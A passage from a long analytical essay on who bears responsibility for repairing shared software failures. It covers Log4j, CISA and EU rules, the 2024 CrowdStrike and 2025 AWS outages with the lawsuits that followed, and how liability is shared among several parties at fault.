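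The maintainers also had no contract with most of these users. Apache's licence offers the software as it is and disclaims liability for damage. This resembles Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability, but the disclaimer is easier to defend here because Log4j's maintainers gave their work away and let anyone inspect it, whereas AECL sold the Therac-25 and kept its code secret. The companies that built Log4j into products they sold got most of the commercial benefit.

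Some of those companies did not understand the arrangement. In January 2022 a large company emailed Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the free data-transfer tool curl, demanding answers about Log4j within 24 hours. Curl does not use Log4j, and the company had never paid him. He offered to answer once the company had a support contract.

### A quick correction and a public race

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba privately reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation. The maintainers were reviewing fixes within a week and released a new version on 10 December, 16 days after the report. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), which draws on nearly 80 organisations and individuals. It explains that the maintainers brought the release forward because a Chinese security firm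 had posted about the flaw on 9 December and attacks had begun.

The maintainers may have revealed the flaw by editing their code in public. Anyone could see the correction in progress, and they had posted a test version on 6 December without a warning. The Board thought the Chinese firm might have worked out the flaw from that version but could not verify this. It recommended that projects treat any visible security change as a public disclosure and publish their advice to users at the same time.

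Researchers then found more flaws in Log4j, and the maintainers released three further versions by 28 December. Organisations that had promptly installed the first fix had to update their systems again. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

The damage was smaller than experts had feared. Five days after the flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit it, though traffic from researchers looking for vulnerable machines was hard to tell from attacks. Some criminals used the flaw to install ransomware. By July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, but the Board relied on what victims chose to report, and many organisations had not collected the information.

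### The Board's findings and recommendations

The Board did not aim to assign blame. It found that Alibaba's engineer had reported the flaw responsibly and that the foundation had clear procedures for checking new code. But a reviewer with the right security experience could have caught the flaw in 2013. The volunteers lacked the resources for such a review, and they told the Board that automated testing would have missed the flaw. Researchers had been presenting ways to abuse the underlying Java feature since at least 2016, five years before anyone reported the flaw in Log4j.

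Organisations coped best if they already knew what software they had and could mobilise people quickly, but few could do both. The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that unrepaired copies would remain in use for a decade or longer.

The Board made 19 recommendations. In the first group, it told organisations to keep looking for old copies of Log4j for years and asked regulators to use their own powers to enforce official security advice. The second group covers ordinary good practice, such as keeping an inventory of software. The Board also wanted companies to pay for the security of the open-source code they use, agencies to let their staff work on it, and a pilot scheme to maintain the components that critical services rely on. The last group is about longer-term changes, and four of its five recommendations begin with "explore", "examine" or "study". One is to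 study whether to change the law on software makers' liability.

Most of this advice was sound, but it did not settle who would have to act. The Board saw that the volunteers lacked money and that the companies using their work had it, yet it only said what each should do. The Board no longer exists, so it cannot keep pressing for its recommendations as the NTSB does.

### How many copies organisations have fixed

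Nobody knows how many copies of Log4j exist, so nobody can say what share organisations have repaired. The available figures come from companies that sell security tools, and each counts something different.

Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java components, reported that about 40% of Log4j downloads in early 2022 were still of vulnerable versions. By 2025 this had fallen to 13%, or about 40 million downloads. Many development teams were therefore still building with a flawed version more than three years after a safe, free one became available. These figures don't measure how many vulnerable copies are installed, because an automated system may download the same file every time it builds a program, and one downloaded file may end up on thousands of machines.

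Veracode, which tests software for flaws, examined about 38,000 applications in late 2023 and reported that 38% used a vulnerable version of Log4j. Only 2.8% used a version with the December 2021 flaw, while 32% used version 1.2, which has other flaws and lost its maintainers' support in August 2015. The 38% figure is therefore evidence of neglect more than of a failed response to the December 2021 flaw, although an owner who has ignored a component for eight years is unlikely to respond well to the next emergency.

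Tenable, which makes scanning tools, found that 72% of organisations still had at least one affected machine in October 2022. That figure overstates the problem because it includes organisations that had repaired thousands of machines and missed one server. The share of machines with the flaw had fallen from about 10% to 2.5%. But on 29% of the affected machines, the flaw had come back after a complete repair, which can happen when someone installs another product containing an old copy of Log4j. Log4j repairs were therefore less permanent than the 737 MAX repair, since installing a new part on a repaired aircraft does not restore its old MCAS software.

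### Ordering agencies to patch

The US government could order its own agencies to update Log4j, but it could not order every company to do so. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, though not to the military or the intelligence services. On 17 December 2021, a week after the first fix, it issued *Emergency Directive 22-02*. By 23 December, agencies had to list their systems that accepted data from the internet and check the software in them against CISA's public list of affected products. They then had to update each affected product, apply a temporary safeguard or remove the product from the network. By 28 December, they had to report what they had done.

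The last option made the directive close to a stop-use order. If no update existed, removal was the only acceptable long-term remedy, and the temporary safeguards were for products an agency could not remove. Agencies therefore did not have to wait indefinitely for a supplier, but unlike the FAA, which inspected each undelivered MAX, CISA had no inspector at each machine. In November 2022 CISA and the FBI disclosed that hackers backed by the Iranian government had entered a federal agency's network through an unpatched Log4j server as early as February that year, weeks after the deadline.

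CISA closed the emergency directive in April 2022 and moved the remaining work under a standing order, Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which it had issued the previous November. The order created a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. CISA adds a flaw only if a remedy exists, and gives agencies a deadline for applying it, usually between one week and six months. Other organisations can read the catalogue but don't have to follow it.

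Everyone sees the same warning but only federal agencies are bound by the date, which allows a rough test of the effect of compulsion. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), written for Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning the internet, found that agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For the most severe flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%.

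The comparison has several weaknesses. Bitsight could see only internet-facing systems and only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue. In the same data, larger organisations fixed listed flaws faster, and federal agencies tend to be large, so size may explain some of the gap. Edwards also does not show how fast agencies fixed flaws before the order, and they may already have been faster. Still, the gap is large enough that the deadline probably explains part of it. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, the order required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise missed deadlines, so scrutiny alone may have had some effect.

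Organisations of all kinds took a median of about 175 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. This gap is weaker evidence that the catalogue speeds up repair, because listed flaws are more often severe. Edwards found that organisations fixed severe flaws faster if they were listed, but fixed medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed either way. Overall, organisations fixed only 40% of listed flaws on time.

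Private companies faced weaker pressure. In January 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data from the Log4j flaw. The Cyber Safety Review Board cited anecdotal reports that the warning prompted a good deal of repair, so it wanted other regulators to back CISA's advice in the same way. Nobody seems to have measured the effect.

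### When there are too many flaws to fix

Patching has since become slower and less complete. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they fully fixed 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, CyberScoop reported. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, argues that the main cause is the growing number of flaws. He cites data from the security company Qualys, a partner in the Verizon study, showing that the number of listed flaws found on organisations' machines rose by 78%, to 527 million. Staff closed a smaller share of them, though the median time to close those they did stayed at nine days. He argues that AI models and other automated tools have made flaws much cheaper to find, while installing a correction still means testing it, scheduling it and making sure nothing else breaks.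 His claim that this work is the main obstacle is plausible, but he acknowledges that he knows of no published breakdown of the costs that would settle it.

CISA (2026) responded in June by replacing the old order with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Agencies now rank each flaw by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate its use, and how much control it gives them. According to CyberScoop, agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and must check whether someone has already broken in. The least risky flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

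The new order concentrates effort where attacks are most likely and leaves some known flaws without a deadline. Sistany thinks this is right given limited staff, but points out that the ranking favours flaws that outsiders can easily find, so a deep design fault in an internal system may end up at the bottom of the list. The order also counts the deadline from the day an agency's own scans find a flaw, if that comes before CISA lists it. This works because scan results go to CISA largely automatically, so CISA could notice if an agency stopped scanning.

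Some of the duty is also moving to suppliers. The order tells agencies to review their contracts, and FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, will require providers to follow matching rules for handling flaws by 7 December 2026.

### Europe puts the duty on the seller

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which became law in 2024, goes further because it covers nearly every maker of software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they sell to governments. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, including one already on the market, has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers of new products must also correct flaws during a support period, usually of at least five years, and provide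 free security updates.

For a flaw like Log4j's, the most important rule is that manufacturers are responsible for the components they build in, including free ones. Carmakers had a similar duty in the Takata recalls. Under the European rule, manufacturers must choose components carefully, report any flaw they find to whoever maintains the component, and share any fix they have written. A company could no longer leave a flawed version of Log4j in a new product on the grounds that volunteers wrote it.

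The Act's duty to correct flaws will not apply to most products sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes them. The Act also does not cover software that a company writes for its own use. Makers must offer automatic security updates where practical, but owners can turn them off.

Sistany also criticizes the reporting duty for beginning only when someone exploits a flaw, which lets a manufacturer find a flaw, rate it as serious and put off the repair without telling anybody. The duties that start in 2027 require manufacturers to have a process for handling flaws, but in his reading they do not require them to fix any particular flaw before a release. A compliance specialist told him that companies would repair flaws early to avoid having to report them. He accepts that this may change which flaws they fix first, but doubts that it gives them more staff.

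A wider duty to report could discourage companies from looking for flaws, since they would have to disclose whatever they found. Governments could also learn of flaws before a fix exists. Chinese rules require companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days of finding them, and the Cyber Safety Review Board feared that the Chinese government could exploit those flaws before they were fixed. Security experts raised a similar worry in 2023 about the European 24-hour rule. That rule covers only flaws that attackers are already using, which reduces the risk, but authorities may still learn of a flaw before its maker has fixed it.

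### What maintainers objected to

The European Commission's first draft, in September 2022, exempted free software only when people supplied it outside a commercial activity, and even charging for technical support could count as commercial. The Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python programming language, warned that it might become liable for any product containing its code, though it earned nothing from those products. In April 2023 the Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations complained in an open letter that lawmakers had largely left them out of the discussion.

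They objected partly on grounds of fairness and partly because a volunteer who faced a manufacturer's duties might stop publishing, which would leave the companies using the code with nobody upstream to correct it. But a blanket exemption for open source would have let companies disclaim responsibility for part of a product by releasing that part as free software.

Lawmakers changed the text in response. The final Act does not cover people who contribute to projects they aren't responsible for, or free software that its makers don't try to earn money from. It also creates a category with lighter duties, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in developing the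 software. It can't be fined, whereas a manufacturer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

This division is sensible because it puts the heaviest duties on the parties that earn money from the product and can deliver the update. The Act may still affect maintainers indirectly if manufacturers send them questionnaires to gather evidence for their own files, as the company that wrote to Stenberg did.

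### Money and ingredient lists

The Act doesn't make manufacturers pay maintainers, so addressing the shortage of resources that the Cyber Safety Review Board described still depends on voluntary and public funding. In February 2022 an industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation, launched a project to help maintainers find flaws in 10,000 widely used programs. Two technology companies gave it an initial $5 million, or $500 per program if spread evenly. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which uses public money to support open-source software, later paid for work on Log4j itself.

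Such funding could prevent some flaws by paying for the kind of review that nobody did in 2013. It would have done little to speed up the repair of Log4j, because the volunteers released the first fix in 16 days and the slow part was getting it installed everywhere downstream.

Downstream repair was difficult partly because owners did not know where to look for Log4j. The usual proposal for solving this is a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. In principle, an owner with such lists could have searched them for Log4j in minutes. The Board asked organisations already using the lists, and none had used them to find the flaw. The lists used inconsistent descriptions, sometimes left out version numbers and were hard for software to read.

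The Board still recommended that software makers supply component lists, and the European Act will require manufacturers to list at least the main components of each product. A list of only the main components might have missed Log4j in 2021, because it was often inside a component that was itself inside another. Manufacturers will not have to give the list to customers, so some owners will still depend on the seller to tell them that they have a problem.

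## Cloud outages, service contracts and supervision of shared suppliers

An organisation that found Log4j in its own software could install the update itself. Customers of a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet, usually have nothing to install, because only the provider can repair the service. A repair reaches every customer at once, which avoids the long search for old copies, but one mistake by the provider can also stop thousands of organisations at the same time. Those customers' contracts mostly determine what they can claim afterwards.

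### How cloud contracts divide responsibility

Cloud providers usually divide responsibility with their customers under what they call the shared-responsibility model. The provider looks after the buildings, machines and networks, and the software that divides each machine among customers. The customer looks after what it adds, such as its data, its programs and its list of who may log in. A customer that rents a bare virtual server must install security updates on it, while one that rents a managed database leaves that work to the provider.

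The same division applies to outages. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, groups its data centres into regions and aims to keep each region running. The customer decides whether to keep a second copy of its system in another region, and pays for it. It is sensible to make each party responsible for what it controls, but customers can't see how the provider's own services depend on one another, so they may not know which failures a second copy would survive.

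Cloud providers usually promise a level of uptime and give credits if they miss it. For ordinary tables in DynamoDB, its database service, AWS promises 99.99% uptime each month. It credits customers with 10% of their monthly DynamoDB bill if uptime falls below that, 25% below 99% and the whole bill below 95%. In October 2025 DynamoDB failed in one region for 172 of the month's 44,640 minutes. If every request failed in that time, uptime was 99.61%, which earns the 10% credit. The credit doesn't depend on lost sales, so a shop that paid $2,000 a month for the database could claim $200.

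Two other terms limit larger claims. One excludes consequential losses, which follow indirectly from the failure, such as missed profits. The other, a limitation-of-liability clause, caps what the supplier owes. AWS's standard agreement sets the cap at what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months, though large customers can negotiate.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Delta Air Lines' computers, and the airline cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta put the cost at $550 million, less $50 million that it saved on fuel, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. CrowdStrike disputes how much it owes. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, put the company's liability below $10 million, Fortune (2024) reported. If he is right, Delta can recover less than 2% of its net loss.

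The exclusion of consequential losses applies first. Overtime for the staff who restarted the computers is probably a direct loss, while bookings that Delta lost later are probably consequential. The cap then limits what Delta can recover for its direct losses. If only a tenth of Delta's loss were direct, that would still be $50 million, and Delta would bear more than $40 million of it under the cap.

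CrowdStrike also blames Delta for recovering slowly, but that explains less of the gap than the contract does. Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025). If Delta's losses had built up evenly, the two extra days would account for about $200 million, leaving $300 million against a cap of less than $10 million. The losses probably didn't build up evenly, so this is only a rough estimate.

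There is a reasonable case for liability caps, because a supplier's customers may all fail together and few suppliers could cover all of those losses at the prices they charge. Delta's claim alone is about a third of CrowdStrike's current quarterly revenue. But under a cap, the supplier pays for only a small part of the losses from a failure it can prevent.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

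CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, watches computers for signs of an attack. Its sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the machine. Customers could choose to stay on a slightly older version of the sensor. CrowdStrike also sent out small files, often several times a day, that the sensor used to recognize new attacks. These files went to every machine at once, including those on older versions.

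One kind of file could define 21 inputs for CrowdStrike's sensor to check, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Testing missed the mismatch, partly because the early files accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July 2024 a new file required a particular value. The sensor tried to read the missing input, read memory it should not have, and crashed Windows, as Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* explains. CrowdStrike's program for checking such files had passed this one.

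CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines crashed each time they started, before they could receive a correction. Staff often had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Tesla could correct its cars remotely, but CrowdStrike's connection to its customers' machines, which had spread the fault within minutes, was little help in repairing it.

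Recovery was still fast compared with a recall. By 29 July, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so almost all the machines were probably working again within ten days.

Ordinary backups offered limited protection because a standby computer running the same sensor would normally have received the same file. Customers could still prepare to rebuild machines quickly, and some rebuilt theirs faster than others. In a letter to Delta's lawyers, CrowdStrike (2024) pointed to the airline's own decisions about upgrading its systems. Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said it depended more on Windows than other airlines did. Delta Air Lines (2024) complained that CrowdStrike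 had pushed the update even to customers that had not enabled automatic updates.

On 25 July, six days after the crash, CrowdStrike added a check to stop the sensor from reading past the end of its list. The company expected the check to be generally available by 9 August and was also adding it to older versions of the sensor, according to its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024). It hired two outside firms to review its code and its release process. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024) reported that a correction to the program that checks new files was due by 19 August, and that new files would go to successive groups of machines so that a fault could be noticed before it reached everyone.

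CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when they receive these files. Customers that wait get protection against new attacks later. The change also moves part of the responsibility to customers, and those that choose the fastest updates will find it harder to complain about the next faulty update.

Nearly all the evidence for these repairs comes from CrowdStrike. The outside reviewers could in principle confirm them, but the company chose those reviewers and no authority had to approve their work. The FAA, by contrast, checked the 737 MAX's corrections before the aircraft flew again.

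### The Amazon failure of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) traces the second outage to a system that AWS had designed to survive failures. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines. Those machines change constantly, so AWS automated updates to the DNS records. A program called the Planner draws up plans for which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the plans into effect, so that if one copy fails the others can carry on.

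Late on 19 October one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address for Northern Virginia, a second Enactor had installed a newer plan there. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its older one. The second Enactor then deleted old plans, including the one the slow Enactor had just installed. The address no longer pointed to any servers, and the automation could not repair it.

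The failure started at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers traced it to DNS in 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but by then other services had problems. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, relies on DynamoDB to track the physical machines that host them. EC2's tracking system must renew a short lease on each machine, and many leases had lapsed. When DynamoDB recovered, the system tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out before finishing.

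AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which cleared the backlog of leases by 5:28 a.m. A backlog of network settings then built up. New servers started without working connections, and the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, began to remove healthy equipment from service. According to AWS, the event ended at 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began. Servers already running before the failure stayed healthy throughout.

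Customers that relied on one region had accepted some of this risk. Customers that used DynamoDB's global tables, which keep copies of the data in several regions, could still reach the copies elsewhere, though these became out of date. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage revived an argument among engineers about spreading systems across regions or leaving the public cloud.

But using a second region did not protect customers from every failure. For more than an hour, some could not sign in to the AWS console outside Northern Virginia. In every region, a defect stopped users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, from querying their data with certain credentials. AWS had moved its support centre to another region as planned, but a fault in a related system still blocked customers from opening support cases. Customers could not have planned around these weaknesses without knowing how AWS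 had built its services.

AWS listed several repairs. It had finished only one of them, switching off the DynamoDB address automation worldwide, when it published its account.

| Fault | Repair | State when AWS reported |
|---|---|---|
| An old plan could overwrite a newer one | Correct the timing error and block incorrect plans | Promised before the automation restarts |
| Load balancers removed too much healthy equipment | Limit how much one load balancer can remove | In progress |
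| EC2's tracking system could not recover by itself | Add tests of its recovery | In progress |
| Delayed network settings built up | Slow incoming work according to the length of the queue | Promised |

AWS commits to publishing an account after its largest failures and to keeping it available for at least five years. These accounts describe the causes and the actions taken, but they show what AWS intended to do more reliably than whether it finished. Customers might not notice an unfinished repair either, because the conditions that set off this failure were rare.

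An outage ten years earlier gives some reason for doubt. *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015) reported that a brief network disruption in September 2015 affected DynamoDB in the same part of the United States and caused problems for customers including Netflix. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* says the failure also spread to other AWS services. The 2025 outage had a different technical cause, so it does not show that the company failed to repair the first fault, but it does show that many services still depended heavily on one database in one region.

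### Delta's lawsuit and the passengers

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024, on nine counts. CrowdStrike asked the judge to dismiss all of them except breach of contract, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Seeks Dismissal For Most Of Delta Lawsuit Claims*. Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on 16 May 2025, and news reports disagree about the result. Transportation Today reported that she had dismissed most of the case, including claims it also described as already withdrawn. ch-aviation (2025) reported that two claims had been withdrawn and that she had dismissed only part of the fraud allegations. The passages from the order quoted in CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* (2025) fit ch-aviation's account.

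| Claim | Position after the May 2025 order |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues, since CrowdStrike had not challenged it |
| Gross negligence | Continues |
| Computer trespass | Continues |
| Fraud | Dismissed for statements before the contract of 30 June 2022; a narrower claim, about a promise not to install an "unauthorized back door", continues |
| Product liability and unfair business practices | Delta had already withdrawn both |

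The judge considered only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and did not find CrowdStrike negligent. She applied what the order calls "indulgent standards", as AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reported. Delta had alleged that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, and CrowdStrike's president had said publicly that the company had got something "horribly wrong".

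The gross negligence claim matters because Georgia courts generally refuse to let a contract shield a party from it. If Delta proves it, the cap may not apply. But Delta's arguments against Georgia's economic loss rule did not persuade the judge. That rule generally stops a party from suing outside its contract for financial losses the contract already covers, and she noted that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to set it aside. Carlinsky still expects any damages to stay in the single-digit millions. According to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, the two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026, and neither the cap nor Delta's share of the fault had been decided.

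Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, and Judge Robert Pitman dismissed their lawsuit against it in June 2025 under the Airline Deregulation Act, a federal law that limits states' power to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services. He reasoned that liability would give security suppliers an incentive to change their practices for airlines, much as federal regulation would, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage*. For someone who wants lawsuits to lead to safer products, that incentive is a reason to allow them. The Fifth Circuit's *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026) upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons, and the passengers asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Chiem's *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (2026).

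Passengers have done somewhat better against Delta, which they accuse of refusing full refunds. In May 2025 federal judge Mark Cohen let five of nine plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of contract and let others rely on the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability for international journeys, Cyber Daily reported. In January 2026 a federal judge let the passengers revive some previously dismissed claims and blocked others, according to Caulder (2026), in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*. In June the US government closed its own investigation of Delta's handling of the disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

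Some customers may have recovered money more quietly. CrowdStrike reported that it had made an "immaterial" amount of settlement offers, all covered by insurance. United Airlines' insurer told an Illinois court that third parties had already fully compensated United for the outage, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer has an interest in making that argument because it is trying to avoid paying.

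### How much reputation explains

Some people argue that cloud providers repair their services without legal pressure because their customers would otherwise leave. Two repairs give this view some support. CrowdStrike added its first check on 25 July 2024, five days before shareholders filed the earliest lawsuit it lists, and no regulator had ordered the change. The company must have expected lawsuits, and that may have influenced its decision, but its contracts gave it little reason to fear paying customers' full losses. AWS also switched off its faulty automation without anyone ordering it to.

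It is harder to show that reputation was the reason. CrowdStrike's customers mostly stayed, including Delta, which was still using Falcon in 2025 while suing over it. CrowdStrike (2026) reported record new subscription revenue for its first quarter and "continued strong retention". In the quarter it reported in November 2026, new recurring revenue was 58% higher than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St. Customers may have stayed because the company repaired the fault quickly, as we would expect if the argument is right. They may also have stayed because changing security software across thousands of machines is expensive, in which case the threat of leaving was never very strong.

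Shareholders did little to discipline CrowdStrike through the courts either. Judge Pitman dismissed their lawsuit in January 2026, finding that the company's statements about its testing were not misleading in context, as ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reported. CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage over two financial years, after insurance, while Delta claims to have lost nearly three times as much.

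Even if concern for reputation explains all of the repairs, it did little to cover customers' losses or reduce their dependence on the same few suppliers. After the outage, CrowdStrike offered customers packages of extra products and time, a kind of compensation that also tied them more closely to the company. Its chief executive, George Kurtz, credited the company's growth in late 2026 partly to customers who "consolidated on the Falcon platform". Consolidating may well be sensible for each customer, but when many do it, the next bad update could reach more machines, and no single customer has much reason to take that into account.

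### Supervising suppliers directly

Financial regulators have begun to supervise shared suppliers directly, because a failure at one could stop many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. In November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical under the act, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

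One of the three authorities leads the supervision of each supplier. It can demand documents, question staff, inspect sites and recommend changes. The supplier then has 60 days to agree to a recommendation or explain why it won't follow it. If the supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the authority can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The authority can also impose this penalty if the supplier doesn't report what it did about a recommendation, but not simply because it rejected one.

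The EU's stronger power works through the banks. As a last resort, national supervisors can require a bank to suspend its use of a supplier or end the contract. This is close to a stop-use order, but moving a bank off its cloud provider could interrupt payments and take years to do safely. The Philips recall had the same difficulty, since some patients would have been in more danger without their machines. The threat of such an order is probably most credible for services that banks can replace easily, but supervisors worry least about those services.

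The UK gave its financial regulators similar powers in 2023. The Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and it designated four, effective 13 July 2026. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can make rules for those suppliers directly, which goes beyond the EU's recommendations. The suppliers must map the systems behind their important services, test how they would cope with disruption, report serious incidents and assess themselves each year. The regulators can also direct a supplier to act, censure it publicly or restrict its services to financial firms.

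Banks keep their own duties under both systems. Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for its legal obligations when a supplier does the work, and it must plan how it would leave any supplier that supports an important function. This avoids a weakness of the Log4j arrangement, in which each party could assume that another was checking. It also means the bank and the supplier may both have a duty to prevent an outage that only the supplier can repair.

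Neither the EU nor the UK system yet has a public record of supervisors getting a fault repaired. The EU designated suppliers a month after the AWS failure, and the UK did so less than five months ago, so neither outage tested the designations. The outages also did not prompt the underlying laws, which the EU passed in 2022 and the UK in 2023. The AWS failure may have sped up the UK designations, because the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked ministers soon afterwards why they had not designated any suppliers. US bank regulators have had the power to examine banks' technology suppliers since 1962, but their experience is of little help because they keep their findings confidential.

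CrowdStrike is also not among the EU's 19 designated suppliers. Neither system covers airlines or hospitals, though they may benefit if a cloud provider improves a service that banks also use. Neither requires suppliers to compensate customers or give up their liability caps. DORA does require financial firms' contracts to include terms such as service levels, rights to end the contract and help from the supplier during an incident. A small bank might struggle to obtain these terms by itself.

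Supervision could even increase concentration if banks come to treat a designated supplier as the safe choice. The UK rules address part of this risk by forbidding suppliers to present their designation as a regulator's endorsement, but a bank's managers may still see it as a sign of safety.

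## Lawsuits and prosecutions when several parties are at fault

Supervisors try to get suppliers to correct weaknesses before they cause harm, while courts usually become involved afterwards, when victims sue or prosecutors bring charges. Lawsuits and prosecutions can still lead to repair, because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. When several parties are at fault, the strength of that reason depends partly on how the law divides liability among them.

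### How the law divides a loss

Under comparative fault, a judge or jury assigns a percentage of the blame to each party that contributed to a harm. The victim can get a percentage too, which reduces the award. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any one defendant, who can then claim the others' shares from them.

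Suppose three companies cause $30 million in harm, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on company A, 30% on B and 10% on C. If all three can pay, A ends up paying $18 million, B $9 million and C $3 million under both rules. The results differ if A is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Rule, with A insolvent | B pays | C pays | Victim's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $9 million | $3 million | $18 million |
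| Joint and several liability | $22.5 million | $7.5 million | None |

The second row assumes that B and C split A's share in proportion to their own fault, three to one. The victim could still demand all $30 million from C, which would then have to recover $22.5 million from B.

Joint and several liability shifts the risk of a wrongdoer's bankruptcy from the victim to the other wrongdoers. It can be harsh on a wealthy company that played a small part, because victims have a strong incentive to pursue it first. Many US states have limited the rule since the 1980s, and some keep it only for defendants who were at least half to blame. In this example, neither B nor C reaches that threshold, so the victim would again recover only $12 million.

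### Whether sharing the bill weakens prevention

The way companies expect to share damages also affects what they do before an accident. Suppose four companies would split any damages equally under strict liability, which makes them pay whether or not they were careless. Any one of them could take a precaution that costs $3 million and averts $10 million of expected harm (the size of the harm times its probability). The precaution is worth taking overall, but the company that took it would spend $3 million to save only $2.5 million of its own expected damages, so none would do it alone. They could split the cost at $750,000 each, but first they would have to know about the risk, find one another and agree. The thousands of companies that built Log4j into their products were in no position to do that.

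However, William Landes and Richard Posner, pioneers of the economic analysis of law, argued in 1980 that sharing damages weakens incentives much less under a negligence rule. Under that rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If three of the companies have been careful, the fourth would have to pay the whole $10 million for being careless, so it will spend the $3 million instead.

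This reply holds as long as each company expects the others to be careful. If all four neglect the precaution and a court finds them equally negligent, each pays $2.5 million again, which is still less than the precaution costs. Negligence law therefore works best when everyone knows in advance whose job the precaution is. That was not clear in the 737 MAX case, where neither Boeing nor the FAA took responsibility for warning pilots about MCAS. Insolvency and contracts can also reduce what a careless company pays, as the liability cap in Delta's dispute with CrowdStrike may do.

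### Boeing accepts the whole civil claim

The lawsuits over the Ethiopian crash could have become a long argument about each party's percentage of fault. Samya Stumo, a 24-year-old American, died on the flight while traveling to her first major assignment for a health charity. In April 2019 her family held a news conference about a lawsuit against Boeing, the FAA, Ethiopian Airlines and Rosemount Aerospace, which made the angle-of-attack sensors.

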